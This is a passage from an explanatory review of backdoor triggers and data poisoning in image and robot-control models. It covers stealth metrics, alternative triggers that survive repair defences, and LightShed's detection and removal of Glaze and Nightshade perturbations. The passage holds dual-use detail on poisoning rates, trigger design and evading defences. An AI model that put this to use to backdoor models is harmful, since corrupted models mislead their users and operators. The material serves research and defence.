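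The patch's advantage depends on the conditions. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the images, its score rose to 0.480, close to the warp's 0.537. On photographs of house numbers, a trigger that leaves the labels unchanged scored lower than the patch (0.493 compared with 0.532), though the attacker poisoned a different share of the images.

A low score also doesn't mean a detector would miss the patch. The score compares amounts of information, and two groups of images can carry the same amount while their features lie far apart. In Liu and colleagues' plots, the images with the patch form a separate cluster from early in training onward, and some detectors look for such clusters. The study doesn't test whether triggers with lower scores escape detectors more often, and it reports no test with viewers. It varies the share of poisoned images but not the strength of each trigger.

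Patches had high LPIPS scores in this study but the lowest scores in *I2I Backdoor*. Abad and colleagues found that a patch and a blend had almost the same LPIPS score on CIFAR-10 (0.018 and 0.019) but very different SSIM scores (0.942 and 0.495). The studies differ in image size, patch and network, and the LPIPS ranking of triggers depends on the set-up, so we cannot assume that patches always score lower.

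### How papers from 2026 use LPIPS

In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) poison the training data of a robot-control model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Each poisoned image contains a visible trigger, by default a yellow sticky note, and a faint perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. The perturbation helps the model learn the trigger by reducing the conflict between what the poisoned and ordinary examples teach, and the attacker does not need it after training.

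They report an average LPIPS of 0.045 and an SSIM of 0.912, and conclude that the changes are minimally perceptible. However, they label the comparison as one of the perturbation, so the scores apparently leave out the sticky note, which a viewer of the training data would also see. The note may not look suspicious, since a sticky note on a table is an ordinary sight, but that doesn't make the image any closer to its original.

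Chen and colleagues report no test with viewers. Their attack succeeded in 84.7% of trials with both the perturbation and the note, 3.2% with the note alone and 0.5% with the perturbation alone. Both parts are necessary, but the perturbation was tested only at full strength or not at all, so the results don't show whether one half as strong would have been enough.

In *ATAAT*, the same object serves as the trigger in training and in use. In *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons the training data with a single trigger and later activates the backdoor with a family of different triggers that the model has never seen. The attacker uses a substitute model to find triggers whose features are close to those of the training trigger. *Lilith* measures how well the backdoor carries over by subtracting the family's average success rate from that of the training trigger, and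 counts a negative result as zero.

*Lilith* sets one stealth limit for the training trigger and another for the later ones. Separate limits make sense because a data screener sees only the training trigger, while a user of the finished model may see only the later ones. Both limits apply to a value computed from perceptual, amplitude and frequency constraints, so meeting them does not show that the triggers would pass a test with viewers.

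Abad and colleagues also look for new triggers, but only after training. They compute the average difference between a model's features with and without the original trigger. For each new image, they then search for a perturbation that produces the target label and moves the features in the direction of that difference. These alternative triggers can defeat a defence that removes only the original one. On CIFAR-10, one repair method cut a patch trigger's success rate to 12%, but the alternative triggers still worked 81% of the time.

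In these 2026 papers, only the alternative triggers have both success rates and LPIPS scores available at three pixel bounds. The table shows results for images 64 pixels wide and a model whose original trigger was a patch. The success rates come from a version of the model retrained to ignore an earlier alternative trigger.

| Pixel bound | Attack success | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 34% | 0.278 | 0.180 |
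| 16/255 | 72% | 0.279 | 0.175 |
| 32/255 | 93% | 0.281 | 0.169 |

It is hard to believe that the attacker could nearly triple the success rate with almost no increase in visibility, as these scores imply. In *RAID*, the same increase in the pixel bound more than quadrupled the average LPIPS. The SSIM scores are also far too low for such small changes. With SSIM's usual constants, a flat grey patch still scores about 0.48 after random noise moves every pixel by 8 levels, and a textured patch scores higher. Most of both scores may come from some other difference between the images, such as a mismatch in how the program scaled their pixel values, rather than from the perturbations.

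Abad and colleagues nevertheless call the alternative triggers consistently stealthy, because all their LPIPS scores are below 0.5. They took this threshold from *R-LPIPS* and did not test it with viewers. By that threshold, one of their original triggers would also count as stealthy on CIFAR-10, with an LPIPS of 0.236, although its SSIM is only 0.014.

The success rates also need a comparison with clean models, because adversarial examples can fool a model that has no backdoor. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers have no effect on clean models, but they do not report how often their search succeeds on one. Some of the gain from a larger pixel bound may therefore come from ordinary adversarial examples rather than the backdoor.

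## LightShed: changes people miss and programs find

A low LPIPS score does not show whether a program would find a backdoor trigger or a protective perturbation. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that recognises images altered by Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools, and removes the alteration. It can easily find perturbations that people can hardly see, without comparing the image to the original.

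### How LightShed recognises a protected image

Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade and run them on clean pictures to make as many protected examples as they need. Foerster and colleagues did this, then trained LightShed on the examples to learn what the perturbations typically look like.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) ran the finished LightShed program in their own experiments and describe how it works in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. Its core is an autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses an image into a short description and whose second half builds an image from that description. LightShed's autoencoder learns to output only the perturbation, rather than reproduce the whole picture as most autoencoders do, so its output for a clean picture should be almost blank.

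To decide whether an image is protected, LightShed computes the Shannon entropy of this output, a measure of how varied its values are:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pixels with the value k. H is 0 if every pixel has the same value, about 0.08 if 1% of the pixels have a second value, and 1 if half of them do. LightShed flags an image when H exceeds about 0.07. If it computes entropy in this standard way, it can flag an image when only 1% of the output's pixels differ from the rest.

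Martin and colleagues also describe the perturbations themselves as low in entropy, meaning more regular than the pictures they alter. This regularity lets a network learn and reconstruct them. LightShed's output then contains a visible pattern instead of being blank, which raises the output's entropy above the threshold.

### Nearly every Nightshade image caught

In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and passed 100% of clean ones. The tests must have included at least about 4,000 Nightshade images, because a single miss in a smaller set would have lowered the rounded rate below 99.98%.

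At that rate, an average of 0.06 out of 300 Nightshade images would get through (300 × 0.0002), and LightShed would catch every image in about 94% of such batches. The best filters in the Nightshade paper's tests caught 47%, which would leave 159. In most of the Nightshade tests, 200 images were enough to corrupt a concept. To get that many past LightShed, a poisoner would have to submit about a million. These estimates assume that LightShed's misses are independent and that images on the web resemble those in the tests.

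The result for clean images matters just as much to a company, because they far outnumber protected ones. Suppose the tests included 4,000 clean images and LightShed classified them all correctly. Its true error rate on clean images could still be as high as about 0.075%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. In a dataset of 100,000 clean images and 300 Nightshade images, LightShed would then wrongly discard at most about 75 clean ones, whereas the caption filter in the Nightshade paper would discard about 10,000.

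Foerster and colleagues also report success against Glaze and other popular tools, and say that a single trained model can recognise images protected by different tools. According to Martin and colleagues' summary, LightShed still reconstructs perturbations accurately when an image carries more than one protection or has been moderately processed.

### Why a low LPIPS score does not help

LPIPS measures how much a poisoned image differs from its original. LightShed is trained on thousands of images, so it can detect a recurring pattern that barely changes any single image.

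Suppose a tool raises or lowers every pixel by 1 brightness level, always in the same pattern, in a picture whose own pixels vary by about 20 levels around their average. The PSNR is about 48 dB, and almost nobody would see the change. A program that has the pattern can still detect it by taking each pixel's deviation from the average, reversing the sign wherever the pattern lowers the pixel, and averaging the results. The pattern adds 1 level to this final average, while the picture's own variation mostly cancels out, leaving a typical error of 20/√N levels for N pixels. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, √N is 512, so the error is only about 0.04 levels and the pattern's contribution is about 25 times as large.

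In real images, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so their variation cancels less completely. Glaze and Nightshade also compute a new perturbation for each picture, so LightShed has to learn a family of related patterns. But it can still add up weak evidence from the whole image, which a viewer cannot do by eye.

Martin and colleagues compared LightShed's internal features for nine pictures, each in four versions: clean, altered by Glaze, altered by Nightshade, and altered by Nightshade and then Glaze. The 36 images grouped mainly by picture, with each protected version close to its original, but a few channels in the middle layers responded much more strongly to the protected versions. A signal confined to a few channels may hardly affect LPIPS, which combines many of them.

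Conversely, a photograph with a new crop or a warmer tint may have a high LPIPS distance from its original, but it contains no protective pattern for LightShed to find.

None of this shows that people miss the changes in the images LightShed detects. Martin and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the perturbations were imperceptible. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* reports that people sometimes notice the changes such tools make, especially the artists who created the work. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who uses both tools, calls this a "necessary sacrifice".

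### Entropy, placement and frequency

Martin and colleagues tie a perturbation's detectability to its entropy, its placement in the picture and its frequency content, which is how quickly brightness varies across the picture. Broad shading has a low frequency and fine grain has a high one.

Their main experiment combined six kinds of noise, six placement patterns and eight strengths, and overlaid each of the 288 combinations on the same clean picture. LightShed then examined the results:

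| Noise | Average entropy of LightShed's output | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (random) noise | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Gaussian noise enlarged 2 times | 0.164 | 41.7% |
| Gaussian noise enlarged 4 times | 0.002 | 0% |
| Noise from Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| Noise from Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| Noise from Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |

The paper presents the last three rows as results for images protected with the tools, but they appear to describe noise derived from the tools and overlaid on one picture in varying strengths and patterns. Each rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of images out of 48, which is 288 divided by six, and the paper's rates by noise, by placement and by strength each give the same total of 174 flagged images out of 288. Because the rows are not detection rates for finished artworks, the 50% for Glaze does not mean that half of all Glaze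 images escape detection, and the 93.8% does not contradict Foerster and colleagues' 99.98%.

The kind of noise had the largest effect. Enlarging the noise makes its grain coarser, and LightShed flagged none of the coarsest noise. Martin and colleagues explain that LightShed was trained on Glaze and Nightshade, so it cannot reconstruct or recognise noise that looks very different. Coarse blotches can be at least as visible as fine grain, so LightShed may have missed changes that a person would see, though nobody tested this with viewers.

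LightShed also flagged 37 of the 48 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, which does not protect them. It might therefore mistake grainy photographs for protected images, despite its perfect score on clean images in Foerster and colleagues' tests.

Average entropy is only a rough guide to detection. Gaussian noise produced a much higher average than Nightshade's noise, but LightShed flagged it less often. LightShed checks each image against a threshold, so a few very high values can raise the average without adding many detections.

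Placement mattered less, with LightShed flagging between 52% and 65% of the images (25 to 31 of 48) for each of the six patterns. Martin and colleagues also report that the tools' perturbations follow the edges and shading of a picture, but their evidence for this is weak. They blacked out one patch of the clean image at a time and measured how much the result differed on average from the protected image. Blacking out a mid-grey patch changes each of its pixels by about 128 levels, while the perturbation changes them by only a few. The maps therefore mostly show how bright each part of the picture is, and almost any faint noise would have produced similar ones. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that lighting dominated the maps for a smoothly shaded cube.

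Martin and colleagues studied frequency content with a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies and directions. Glaze and Nightshade added energy mainly in directions that were already strong in the picture. They say this makes the perturbations predictable enough for a network to reconstruct. This explanation is reasonable, but they used different pictures for this analysis (42 in all) than for studying LightShed's internal features, and they did not measure how detection changes when a tool's energy is spread differently. The tests with enlarged noise are more direct evidence that frequency matters.

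In a later version of the work, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma tried less regular noise that was finer in textured areas, coarser in flat ones, and varied randomly between pictures. LightShed detected it more easily than Glaze's noise but less easily than Nightshade's, so irregularity alone did not hide it. They caution that detectors that do not reconstruct the perturbation may respond differently.

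### Applying two protections

Scientific American reports that Zakuga runs her pictures through Nightshade and then Glaze on the advice of Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago computer scientist whose team developed both tools. In Martin and colleagues' experiment, LightShed detected the noise from this sequence most easily, flagging all 48 images, compared with 45 for Nightshade's noise and 24 for Glaze's.

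Adding Nightshade to an image protected only by Glaze makes detection much more likely. When both tools were used instead of Nightshade alone, LightShed detected only three more images out of 48, all versions of the same picture. Two perturbations usually change an image more than one does, and LightShed had learned to recognise both, but the experiment does not show which of these increased detection. Martin and colleagues did not test the tools in the opposite order.

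### Whether stronger noise is easier to detect

Martin and colleagues also varied the strength of the noise. They multiplied it by a mask, a second image whose brightness determines how much noise each pixel receives. A mask with an average brightness of 0.8 lets through eight times as much noise on average as one of 0.1. The results for all six kinds of noise together were:

| Strength | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
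|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30.6% | 50.0% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Stronger noise was clearly easier to detect up to about the middle of the range. The detection rate could not exceed 83.3%, because one of the six kinds of noise always went undetected. At the highest strengths, detections fell from 26 to 24 out of 36 images. Martin and colleagues suggest that this happens because heavy noise starts to resemble artistic texture, but a drop of two images is too small to establish that stronger noise becomes harder to find.

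The averages also understate how well LightShed finds faint noise from Nightshade. It flagged every image with the combined noise, including all six at the lowest strength. Across all strengths, it missed only three images with Nightshade's noise, so it must have flagged at least three of the six at the lowest. That makes at least 9 of the 11 images it flagged at that strength, so it flagged at most two of the 24 with Glaze's noise or one of the three kinds of Gaussian noise. Making the noise fainter therefore hid Glaze's noise much better than Nightshade's.

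In this experiment, Martin and colleagues measured detection at different noise strengths, but they ran Glaze and Nightshade only at their default settings and scaled the resulting noise. The results therefore don't show how detection depends on a tool's LPIPS budget, because with a smaller budget the tools might compute a perturbation with a different form, not just a fainter one. A direct test would run Nightshade on many artworks at budgets of, say, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.14 and record LightShed's detection rate for each.

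### Whether fainter noise is easier to remove

There is less evidence about how a perturbation's strength affects its removal than about how it affects detection. A fainter perturbation might be easier to remove because there is less of it. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removes Nightshade's protection, but this does not show how removal depends on strength.

Martin and colleagues' results suggest that faint noise could be harder for LightShed to remove. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.26 at the highest noise strength to 0.05 at the lowest, which they interpret as a sign that it reconstructs less of the noise. If so, it would also remove less. But this evidence is indirect, because entropy measures how varied the output is, not whether it matches the noise that was added. Faint noise that remains may also be too weak to protect the picture.

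Removal methods that do not look for a particular pattern may behave differently. One that alters the whole picture slightly should erase a faint perturbation more easily than a strong one. However, Hönig and colleagues' methods worked even against Glaze's most protective settings, so a stronger perturbation does not guarantee protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary programs for altering pictures can already defeat such protections, and that the threat may grow as these programs improve.

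*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a related trade-off for image classifiers. An attacker who makes a backdoor harder to repair also makes it easier to detect, and vice versa. This resembles the choice between strong and faint noise, except that the defender repairs a trained model instead of cleaning a picture.

### When detection serves the owner

LightShed's researchers say they want to help artists by exposing the weaknesses of current tools. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi calls the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses". Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the announcement. The LightShed project page says the researchers share their code only on request and only for research. This restricts casual use, but a company with enough expertise could probably build a similar detector,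 since it could generate the examples with the public tools.

Because the tools are publicly available, they struggle to stay ahead of detectors. A new version of Nightshade may produce patterns that an existing detector does not recognise, but anyone can download that version and generate examples to retrain the detector. Zhao calls digital security a "cat-and-mouse game", and his colleague Heather Zheng told Scientific American that the team was still looking for the best balance between disrupting models and preserving the image.

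Nightshade's defenders also argue that it can help an image's owner even when it is detected. If a company drops the detected image from its training data, the owner gets what an opt-out request would have achieved. Zhao adds that the cost of cleaning and filtering scraped images could, in theory, encourage companies to pay for licences.

The argument works only if the company drops the image. If it removes the perturbation and keeps the image, the owner is in the same position as without Nightshade, apart from the cost to the company. With a detector that catches 99.98% of protected images, the company could drop almost all of them or, if removal works, train on almost all of them.

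A company that scrapes the web may well prefer to drop protected pictures. Dropping 300 Nightshade images from a dataset that also has 100,000 clean ones would remove only about 0.3% of the data. That suits an owner who only wants to keep a picture out of training. But it weakens Zhao's economic argument, because a company that can cheaply identify and discard protected pictures has little reason to pay for them. It has more reason to buy a licence when it needs those pictures and cannot clean them reliably.

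The argument does not carry over well to Glaze. Someone who wants to copy a particular artist needs that artist's pictures, so discarding them would defeat the purpose. If a detector flags them, the copier has a strong reason to try to remove the protection. The argument also fails for an attacker who poisons images to corrupt a model, because discarded images cannot change what the model learns.
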